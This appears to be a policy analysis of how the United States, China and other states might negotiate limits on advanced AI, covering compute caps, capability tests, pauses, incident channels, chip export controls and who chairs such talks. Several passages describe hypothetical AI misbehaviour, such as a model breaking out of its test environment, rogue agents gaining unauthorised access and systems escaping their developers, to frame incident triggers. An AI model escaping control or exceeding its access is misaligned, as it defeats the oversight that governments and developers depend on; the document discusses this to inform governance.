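Chip ceilings make the old problem of ratios especially hard. If states froze their holdings at the shares estimated by the UN's scientific panel, the ratio between the United States and China would be about five to one, which is more unequal than the five-to-three naval ratio that Japan rejected. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that the language of arms control could be used to "entrench existing technological disparities". Equal ceilings would meet this objection, but they would require either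 American companies to give up most of their chips or the United States to let China build up to the same level, which US export controls are meant to prevent. Neither government seems likely to accept the other's preferred number.

### Tested capability

A capability threshold comes closest to what governments worry about. Under one, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would trigger an obligation however much compute went into it. Lianhe Zaobao's *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* reports that Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore argues that rules should depend on what a model can do, not on its nationality, with equal duties and independent checks for China and the United States. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. According to The Indian Express'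 *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, he would station an outside evaluator inside each laboratory to apply them.

Tests aren't yet good enough to be the only basis for a limit. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change in how testers phrase a question can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can foresee every harmful use. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Testing a finished model also comes late, because a model that fails already exists and somebody can steal it. Testers can reduce this problem by examining the model at intervals during training.

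Researchers also disagree about who has to prove what. Luca Righetti observes that a model that cannot do the test task is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, because knowing the biology in an exam is different from helping a beginner in a laboratory. He recommends tests whose results would convince a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial in which non-experts attempt the work with and without AI. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe before continuing. An unclear result would let the developer continue under Righetti's rule but not under Miotti and Wasil's. Current tests often give unclear results, so the choice of rule would decide most real cases.

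Capability rules formally treat countries equally but bind the leader first, because its models reach each threshold first, which makes the rules easier for a follower to accept. They also give influence to whoever designs the tests, and most of the public institutes that do this belong to a network that doesn't include China. Lin Chin-fu, a law professor in Taiwan quoted by Lianhe Zaobao, sees a similar danger among companies, where the rules may protect a few large laboratories and keep smaller firms out if those laboratories dominate the standards.

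### A pause for a fixed time

A timed pause would most closely resemble the building holiday of 1922. Governments would only have to stop at the same time and set a date to meet again, without agreeing on how dangerous any model is or on a permanent ranking.

States that agreed to a pause would still need a unit, such as the size of a training run, to define what stops. When Charles Evans Hughes proposed a pause in building battleships in 1921, he could point to a ship on a slipway. A pause on "frontier training" means little until states decide how large a run has to be to count, and whether a company may keep improving last year's model. Such a pause also would not stop developers from buying chips or devising better methods. If they continued to do so, they would resume training from a stronger position when the pause ended, and progress that would have been gradual could come in a sudden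 jump.

These details determine whom a pause favours. A halt to all large training runs preserves the leader's advantage, while a halt only to runs beyond the current best model lets followers catch up. Amodei wants both slower frontier development and tighter limits on chip sales to China, so Chinese suspicion is understandable. The state newspaper China Daily called appeals by American AI executives for restraint a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Beijing rejected those appeals in the same week that its minister of state security listed six main risks from AI (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

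### Rules on automated AI research

Some researchers worry most about AI systems that build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If this process speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, the yearly efficiency gain rises, and no schedule written in advance can keep up. A limit on automated AI research would address this cause directly.

AI research done by AI systems is also the hardest of the five to measure. A system that fixes a programmer's code is assisting with research, and one that plans an experiment, runs it and rewrites the training method is conducting it, but many small steps lie between the two. Negotiators could measure the share of a laboratory's compute that agents use for research, or require a person to approve each change to the training process. A company could satisfy the second rule by having an engineer approve every change without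 reviewing it.

MIRI's draft avoids the distinction by restricting the research itself, whoever does it. The restricted research includes better methods for training frontier models, training spread across ordinary computers, and more efficient AI chips. A new agency would classify each activity as controlled or banned. These restrictions would keep a compute cap from becoming less effective over time, but they would also cover academic papers and conversations between colleagues, which governments can't count or inspect as they can chips.

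A ban on recursive self-improvement would hurt the leader most if it has the best research agents. It would also hurt a country that makes up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms. Neither side seems ready to accept one. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names it as a risk, but The Indian Express notes that the framework is guidance, not law.

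### Red lines or graded responses

Any of these units can serve as a red line, a fixed point that nobody may pass. Liu Chong, an arms control specialist, thinks AI moves too fast for this. He directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think-tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In a proposal published on 28 September 2026, days after the US-China summit, he called for the United States and China to track how risks change and match each level of risk with a level of response, according to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

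Liu would begin with shared definitions. The two sides would agree on how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when its behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They would not have to adopt the same AI policy or show each other their models. He wants the arrangement to be small enough to survive if the wider rivalry worsens.

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment. At the lowest level, the developer's government might only have to record the event. If the model reached computers in another country, the government would have to notify that country within a day. If the developer could not stop the model, similar training would have to halt. The parties could add a new kind of incident to the list without renegotiating a FLOP threshold.

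The weakness of a graded scheme is that somebody has to decide which level applies. Without independent staff, each government would judge its own companies and have a strong incentive to choose the lower level. A fixed limit doesn't depend on that judgment. A battleship of 36,000 tons was over the limit whatever its owner thought of the risk. A fixed limit is cruder, but it leaves governments less to argue about in a crisis.

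Liu's colleague Li Yan, who heads the think-tank's institute for technology and cybersecurity, is more open to fixed limits. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li writes that one mark of healthy rivalry is a multilateral framework that caps the intensity of competition or draws red lines. The two positions overlap, because Liu's last question, when to stop training, also calls for a red line at the top of his scale.

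The planned channel for AI incidents will require a smaller version of the same decision. As the consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Washington and Beijing must agree how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other. A threshold for notification is much easier to accept than one for shutting down a training run, and the two governments could learn from it whether they mean the same thing by a dangerous model.

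## What do the United States, China and Russia want from such talks?

The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so a limit on advanced AI would achieve little without them. Both governments say they want to reduce the risks, and both could lose a lot from the wrong agreement. Russia has far less AI to limit, but it is a major nuclear power with a veto in the UN Security Council. In November 2026 its president met the American and Chinese leaders together for the first time.

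| Power | Stated position | Material interest |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects global regulation and any slowdown, but accepts an incident channel and "joint guardrails" with China | Keeping its lead, and keeping the best chips away from China |
| China | Wants AI to stay under human control and the UN to be central to its governance | Getting more computing power, and avoiding rules that make its second place permanent |
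| Russia | Would discuss military AI by consensus among all the big powers; its view of limits on civilian models is unclear | Probably a seat at the table, since it has little computing power to give up |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. Officials followed up in Geneva in 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation raised the danger of AI systems escaping human control, but that the Chinese side treated this as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls on chips.

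In Peru that November, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This was easier to agree on because neither side wants software to start a nuclear war, and neither had to reveal anything about its models or count its chips. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest.

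Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Officials and industry saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that, before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, shared alarm over the model led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official said the channel's form and level of formality were still undecided.

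By September the subject had moved into trade diplomacy. China's Commerce Ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Using the trade mechanism gave the talks senior leaders and an existing routine without a new office. It also means the people discussing AI safety are bargaining over tariffs and rare earths at the same time.

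Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as well as what the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, whose next meeting is due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He did not propose a limit on either country's models in these reported remarks.

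The presidents met again for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026). In Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when anyone would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

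The unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions is a little more specific. Bessent said it applied to major operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person might then formally approve each operation without exercising much judgment.

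It is not clear whether the exchange due by November took place, so no result can be credited to it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the confirmed date and described preparations under the trade mechanism. The leaders' meeting on 19 November therefore doesn't seem to have been the planned session. On 24 November, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in which Gilad Abiri was still looking ahead to what the dialogue should discuss next. He suggested the duties that developers must meet before they release a system.

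### An incident channel without a trigger

The September announcement did not define an incident or specify what one government must tell the other. Two months later the channel's scope and operation were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian opinion article, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like, but there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

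Experts who spoke to VOA set the trigger at different levels. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach in July would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

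A low trigger would give earlier warning but require governments to disclose more about their companies' failures, while a high one would let them stay silent until the damage was serious. The trigger could also vary by type of incident. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

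Each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it could hardly notify the other side of incidents it had not heard about. Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Two national offices could do it without a joint secretariat if they used the same definitions. He adds that whether the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A warning that helps the other side contain a rogue agent may also reveal how the agent works and which systems it can break into.

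### Why the leader resists limits

Trump explained the American objection to reporters after the September summit, saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because others wanted to stop its progress while it was ahead. He put the lead over China at a year or a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

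This reflects a belief that AI is a winner-takes-all race. Large American developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. If the first such system could improve itself and outpace competitors, a one-year lead might become permanent, and the leader could lose that advantage by pausing even briefly. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think-tank, said in May that because of this reasoning there was almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks on AI governance with China. Bessent also argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

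A lead can also be a reason to accept limits, because a country that is a year ahead can slow down a little and stay ahead. The winner-takes-all argument also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If it can't, winning the race would make an accident happen sooner. Trump seems to have come to share some of this worry. When he announced the joint guardrails, he said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super".

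Trump's positions are hard to combine into one policy. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global regulation at APEC while Xi called for cooperation on safety. A day later, Trump announced guardrails with China. These statements are compatible if he objects mainly to rules that other countries or an international body would help write. But at APEC he also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which seems to rule out most limits, including those agreed with Xi alone.

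### Why the follower suspects a trap

Sullivan says that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" on a capability as a trap. They have some reason to be suspicious of a cap that would preserve the American lead, since the United States already restricts China's access to chips. They could see a warning about runaway AI as a safety argument for a policy that Washington wanted anyway.

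The risk of losing control of AI also looked more remote to China in 2024. Sullivan thinks its leaders saw that risk as abstract because they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was the goal. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says China sees "multiple races" instead of one. The state has encouraged companies to use AI in manufacturing, robots and other parts of the economy. This gives Chinese negotiators a strong argument that if only American companies are trying to build a system that might escape control, those companies are the ones that should stop.

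Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that people in the American AI community can't believe China isn't pursuing AGI, and wonder whether its focus on applications hides a secret programme. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, thinks China has fallen behind for lack of computing power, not by choice. Leaders of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly about the shortage, and some have said they may never catch up. Chinese companies are also short of money. Sheehan compared OpenAI's value of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market.

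A Chinese refusal to accept a proposed cap would not prove that China has a secret AGI programme. A country with no interest in AGI would lose little by accepting a cap, but China could still refuse because it distrusts the proposer or expects to want larger models later.

American officials, too, fear that an agreement would work against them. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins easier terms. Many in Washington now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity agreement under President Obama put American companies at a disadvantage. In a memo, the White House also accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing it. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities at lower cost. If it works well enough,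 a cap on training compute would restrain the original developer more than the copier, who needs much less compute.

China's stated position is more cooperative than these suspicions suggest. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China wants a fair, UN-centred system of global AI governance and is willing to continue its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing gives up little by taking this position while the United States rejects a UN role. The Tribune's article describes China as taking the high ground in its language "while conceding nothing on capability".

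### Chips in the bargain

U.S. export controls already limit China's computing power without its consent, while leaving American companies free to build. Chinese negotiators will therefore probably ask for relief from the controls before they accept any shared cap. American negotiators will probably resist, because the controls protect the U.S. lead whether or not the talks succeed.

The US government tightened the controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department's new rules of 16 November are meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, where they can rent computing power without buying the hardware. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, is an obvious option, because China did so in 2025 and the United States is still trying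 to restore its supply.

Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, although its delegation had quickly turned to export controls in Geneva. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that this was unsurprising, since Beijing was emphasising the broad direction of relations. China may still link chips to AI safety. Bessent and He can discuss chips in the trade talks, where either side can make that connection without putting it in a leaders' statement.

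The American position on chips is not settled either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, has been more hawkish. Trump says he wants to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but he also warns that China will then make its own. For now, the best American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent says they have ordered few while China builds its own supply. If so, permission to buy more H200s would matter little to China, and Washington would have to offer something better to get China to accept a limit.

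A more generous offer to China could undermine the limit it was meant to secure. If the UN panel's shares are treated as units, the United States has 75 and China has 15. If China accepted a cap in exchange for enough chips to double its holdings, the US advantage would fall from 5:1 to 2.5:1. As long as both sides kept the cap, China could use the extra chips to run models in factories and hospitals, which is what it says it wants them for. If the agreement collapsed, China could train much larger models than before. The United States would therefore want assurance in advance that the chips were not being used to train frontier models, which counting chips cannot provide.

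Rented computing power would be easier to take back than exported chips. The owner of a data centre outside China could cut off a customer whose government had broken the agreement, whereas chips already delivered to China would stay there. The United States could in principle offer supervised rental as part of a deal. The rules of 16 November instead restrict such rental, although the United States could offer to relax them later.

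### What both governments have to fear

An AI system that escapes its developer could do damage in either country, whichever is ahead. Stolen or copied models could also reach criminals and terrorists, who have less to fear from retaliation than governments do. The White House memo on distillation says people who copy models deliberately remove the safety protections. Both governments therefore have a reason to warn each other about accidents and to keep dangerous models away from non-state attackers, even while they compete.

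How far this fear should take them depends on what a limit would cost. Suppose a limit lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, the disaster would do harm *H*, and the limit costs a government *C* in lost advantage. The government gains from the limit if

*d* × *H* > *C*.

A limit that lowers the probability by two percentage points is worth accepting if the lost advantage is worth less than 2 percent of the harm. Trump has called the wider alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune, and anyone who believes that will put *d* close to zero and refuse almost any limit. Mythos and the Hugging Face breach gave officials reason to raise their estimates. Chip policy tends to move *C* in opposite directions for the two governments, because one gains some of the advantage the other loses.

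Fear of accidents is therefore a better argument for measures with a small *C*, such as incident warnings and shared testing methods, than for a cap on training. The talks so far fit this pattern. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a realistic short-term goal is for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Abiri's proposed topic, duties before release, would fit this approach because each government could impose them on its own companies.

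Another serious accident could make the two governments more willing to talk. The Biden administration's warnings about runaway AI achieved little in Geneva, but within weeks of Mythos's appearance, an administration much less sympathetic to such warnings was exploring an emergency channel. An accident might also make the governments blame each other, especially if an AI agent from one country caused damage in the other and nobody could quickly show that it was unintended. An agreed procedure for incidents would be most valuable then, but the governments would have to settle it beforehand.

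### Three powers in Shenzhen

Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin met on 19 November for about 70 minutes, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their joint declaration is short. According to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), it has a preamble and four points:

- The three countries committed to reforming the UN.
- They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
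- They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
- They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

Neither the declaration nor the summary by the Russian state news agency TASS, *Putin, Trump, Xi adopt Peace Declaration*, mentions AI. However, Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* reported that the leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI, among other issues. They may have discussed this privately, or the report may have mixed in details from the separate Trump–Xi meeting on the same day.

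China hosted the summit, but the declaration does not name a next host, a date, a working group or an office to prepare the nuclear dialogue, so the three foreign ministries would have to arrange these themselves. They also lack a recent agreement to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and no successor includes China.

If the nuclear dialogue begins, AI in nuclear command would be a natural subject to add. The United States and China could invite Russia to accept the same sentence they agreed on in Peru. This would give the three governments a small agreement on AI, though it would not cover how companies develop AI. The declaration's emphasis on "state consent" suggests that they would be less willing to let an outside body judge whether they had kept the agreement.

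Much less is known about what Russia wants from limits on advanced AI in general. In the opening remarks quoted in Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace'*, Putin stressed equality, a balance of interests and the three countries' shared responsibility for security, but did not mention AI. In June Russia had been willing to discuss military AI in talks that decide by consensus, which would give it a seat and a veto.

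Russia's material interests favor the same position. It shares the remaining 10 percent or so of computing power with every other country, so a cap on the largest training runs would probably constrain it little while slowing down two stronger countries. Controls on military uses could constrain it more. This is an inference from Russia's position, and its government could disagree.

### Should Washington and Beijing agree first?

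One view is that the United States and China should settle the main terms first, and other countries can join afterwards. Two governments with nine-tenths of the computing power could cover most frontier development by themselves. They could also exchange sensitive information more easily in a small meeting than in front of twenty delegations, some of them allied with the other side. Trump has shown interest in guardrails only through bilateral talks.

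The Tribune's article objects that a private channel between the two powers does nothing to "verify, standardise or include", and warns that a dialogue about strategic stability could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone else. It contrasts the channel with the middle powers' call in September for common standards and a possible UN body. It also advises India to help shape the definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before the two powers settle them. Otherwise, states that join later would have to accept those definitions or stay out.

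A cap that applied only inside the United States and China would also have a practical problem. It would leave open the gap that the rules of 16 November are meant to close, and companies from either country could use it. Trump says he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad, but he can't stop foreign companies from building them. The two governments would need the countries that host data centres to report who is using the chips and for what, and those countries could ask in return for a say in the rules.

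A bilateral agreement would also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents needn't intervene in every dispute. A wider group would reduce this danger, though not remove it, because more governments would have a reason to keep the talks going if one of the leaders lost interest.

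Starting with only the United States and China makes much more sense for the incident channel than for a cap. They can agree on when to warn each other without asking anyone else, and other states could adopt the same criteria later. The two countries could also draft the first figures for a cap, but they would need to bring in the other states with large data centres before finalising them.

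## Who chairs, hosts and keeps the record?

If every state deals directly with every other, *n* states need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines of communication, which is one for two states, 15 for six, 190 for twenty and 595 for thirty-five. If one state acts as a hub, the group needs only *n* − 1 lines, or 19 for twenty states.

A hub helps even more when a draft keeps changing. If each of twenty governments sends its amendments to all the others, one round takes 380 messages. Each foreign ministry then has to merge the changes itself, and they will probably end up with different drafts. If they send their amendments to a hub that merges them and returns one text, the round takes 38 messages and everyone has the same draft.

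One government can do all of this work, as China did when it hosted and chaired the Six-Party Talks. The group can also split the work, with one state chairing, another providing the building and a third keeping the documents. The choice matters because a state that does everything hears from all the others and becomes their main source of information about the talks.

### What a chair can do

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why governments that guard their sovereignty still let a chair control the procedure. Talks among many states tend to break down in certain ways, which a chair can prevent by managing the agenda, brokering between the parties and representing the group.

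An agenda can be too crowded or too thin, or it can keep shifting because different coalitions form on different questions. Governments that agree that AI should be limited may split one way over chips and another over testing. The chair decides which question the meeting takes up first and when to move to the next.

Brokering matters because negotiators hide what they would accept. Suppose state A would accept any cap on training compute up to 10²⁵ FLOP, but publicly demands 10²³ or less. State B would accept any cap from 10²⁴ upwards, but publicly demands at least 10²⁶. Their public positions don't overlap, although both would accept anything between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. A chair who has heard each side's real position in private can propose a figure in that range.

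Representation means speaking for the group to outsiders. In AI talks these would include companies and governments that had not joined.

The same powers let a chair serve its own government. In the example, a chair that wants strict limits can propose 10²⁴ and one that wants loose limits can propose 10²⁵. Both sides would accept either figure, and neither would know how much more it could have got. Tallberg expects chairs to take such opportunities. Besides having private information, chairs control the order of business and who may speak, and they sum up what the meeting has decided.

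According to Tallberg, chairs usually get much of their technical and procedural expertise from a secretariat. Without one, the chair's own ministries have to supply it. This favours large, rich states with many AI specialists, which are also the states most likely to have a strong interest in the result.

Decision rules limit what a chair can gain. If a proposal needs everyone's consent, the chair can only choose among outcomes that every state prefers to no agreement, and there may be few of these. The chair has more freedom under majority voting because it can leave out the states with the most extreme demands.

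Tallberg, in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, tested the theory on six EU negotiations from 1999 to 2002, when the presidency passed to a new member state every six months. He chose cases in which the presiding government held views at one end of the range, so that any pull in its direction would be easier to see. He concluded that presidencies made agreements more efficient and steered them in their own favour. Cases chosen this way are better evidence that chairs can do this than of how often they do.

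Some scholars expect chairs to hold back because everyone thinks a chair should be impartial. Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the EU Council's legal service, called the presidency a responsibility without power. The two views are partly compatible, since others will soon stop confiding in a chair that openly favours itself. Blavoukos and Bourantonis also found that chairs can be very important, but only if their initiatives have enough political support, and only within the limits set by their mandate and the decision rules.

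### Daily chairs and neutral brokers, 1972–75

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe gave its chairs very little power. It brought together 35 states, including both superpowers and nearly every country in Europe, while two hostile alliances divided the continent. Preparatory talks began near Helsinki in November 1972 and took more than six months to settle the agenda and the rules. Most of the drafting took place in Geneva between September 1973 and July 1975, and the leaders signed the Final Act in Helsinki that August.

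In Geneva, the chair of each working body rotated daily among the states in French alphabetical order. This treated the states equally and prevented either alliance from controlling the procedure. It also gave each chair enough time to call on speakers but not to learn what the other states would accept.

The host governments supplied the office. Finland and Switzerland each appointed an executive secretary, whom the other participants had to approve. Each secretary hired the staff for their stage of the conference and answered to the participants, not to the host. The states shared the costs on an agreed scale. The six largest contributors, including the United States and the Soviet Union, each paid 8.8 percent. The conference became a permanent organisation only in the 1990s.

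Diplomats from neutral states such as Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland did much of the brokering. They held informal meetings and carried proposals between the blocs. In July 1974 they helped end a long deadlock over humanitarian questions with a package deal. The West could move ahead with the text on contacts between people, and the Soviet side got a reference to each state's right to determine its own laws and regulations.

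Tallberg's theory fits this case fairly well. The parties needed a broker, and when the official chairs couldn't fill that role, other states did. The neutral states had their own interests, such as getting more warning of military manoeuvres than the superpowers were keen to give. But both blocs could talk to them without having to obey them.

In AI talks, middle powers could play this role even if the United States and China would never let them chair. Time would be a bigger problem, because drafting in Geneva took 22 months. AI agents' capacity for software tasks would double three to five times in that period at the rate the UN's scientific panel estimates.

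### A new president every four weeks

The Conference on Disarmament, which also meets in Geneva, has UN staff to support it, so it serves here only as a comparison. It has 65 members and decides by consensus. Its presidency passes to the next member in English alphabetical order every four working weeks, so there are six presidents a year.

The conference finished its last treaty, a ban on nuclear tests, in 1996 and has been mostly deadlocked since. Its members need consensus on a programme of work before they can negotiate, and they have to agree on a new one every year. They agreed on one in 2009 but never carried it out. A president who starts consultations one month has to hand them over the next, often to a government with different priorities.

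The members are deadlocked because they disagree about which treaty to negotiate and any of them can block the choice, not because their presidents serve short terms. The European conference changed chairs daily, but enough governments there wanted a result. The permanent staff in Geneva can preserve every document and brief every new president, but they can't make the members want an agreement.

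Tallberg argues that states tolerate a biased chair under rotation because their own turn will come. That incentive is weak in the Conference on Disarmament, which has 65 members and six presidents a year, so each member waits almost eleven years. In talks on AI limits, a government that accepted an unfavourable threshold today would get its turn long after the threshold had become irrelevant. Alphabetical rotation also puts states in the chair regardless of their reputation. Syria presided in 2018, and the US ambassador walked out in protest. North Korea presided in 2022, while under UN sanctions for its nuclear programme.

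The six presidents of each year have coordinated their plans since 2006, and they later included the last president of the previous year and the first of the next. This has made handovers easier but has not ended the deadlock.

### Leaving the files in one place

Three groups that coordinate export controls have worked for decades without an independent secretariat. Each meets regularly and decides by consensus, but they divide the administrative work differently.

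| Group | Chair | Who keeps the papers moving |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Changes about once a year | The French foreign ministry in Paris |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1970s | Changes about once a year | Japan's mission in Vienna |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Always Australia | Australia's foreign ministry |

In the missile and nuclear groups, the chair runs the main meeting and a permanent point of contact circulates documents, so the files don't have to move when the chair changes. Russia chaired the missile group when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the point of contact was in Paris. If the chair had also controlled the mailing list and the archive, the other members would have depended on Russia for both.

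The nuclear group is the more useful precedent for AI because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. China takes part even though it has poor relations with Japan and the group's paperwork goes through a Japanese mission. It probably accepts this because the job is clerical. If the point of contact also summarised the debate or chose which proposals to circulate, it would have some of the power that Tallberg attributes to chairs, and China would have more reason to object.

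Australia's permanent chairmanship of the Australia Group offers the most continuity but the least protection against bias. Members accept it partly because they want much the same export controls and Australia isn't powerful enough to dominate the group. China and Russia aren't members. The arrangement would be hard to copy for AI limits, because a permanent chair would have to satisfy governments that suspect each other's motives.

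Even the nuclear group has an easier task than AI negotiators would, because its members mainly restrict what outsiders can buy from them and don't limit their own programmes. A biased chair could therefore do them less harm.

### The American year at the G20

Each G20 chair serves for a year, and the United States has used its 2026 presidency to promote its own view of AI rules. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

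The ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and agreed on guidelines the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all G20 members had endorsed them, and Business Standard reported that this included China and Russia. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Lutnick called the result "a historic moment of unity".

In G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to write new ones only for gaps. A government that follows this advice has less need for a new regulator, but the ministers never tell it not to set one up. The agreed text is therefore milder than Business Standard's description of the guidelines as advice to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. It doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence".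 The ministers also call on members to preserve their sovereignty over emerging technologies, while allowing for "engagement in international discussions".

The episode supports both halves of Tallberg's theory. The chair chose the subject and the approach. According to prepared remarks reported by GDN Online, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had planned to tell the ministers that countries signing on would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", and the principles use nearly the same wording. But consensus seems to have limited what the chair could get. The EU already has an AI law and an office to enforce it, so it was unlikely to accept a flat rule against new regulators. The early drafts aren't public, so this can't be confirmed.

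The principles are not binding, and by early December 2026 the G20 leaders had not adopted them. Their summit, at President Trump's golf club in Doral, Florida, was still to come.

The leaders' declaration shows agenda control on other subjects. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that two delegates, speaking anonymously about private talks, said American officials had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender. The White House and State Department did not immediately comment. If the delegates are right, a chair could keep AI limits off the agenda without having to vote against them.

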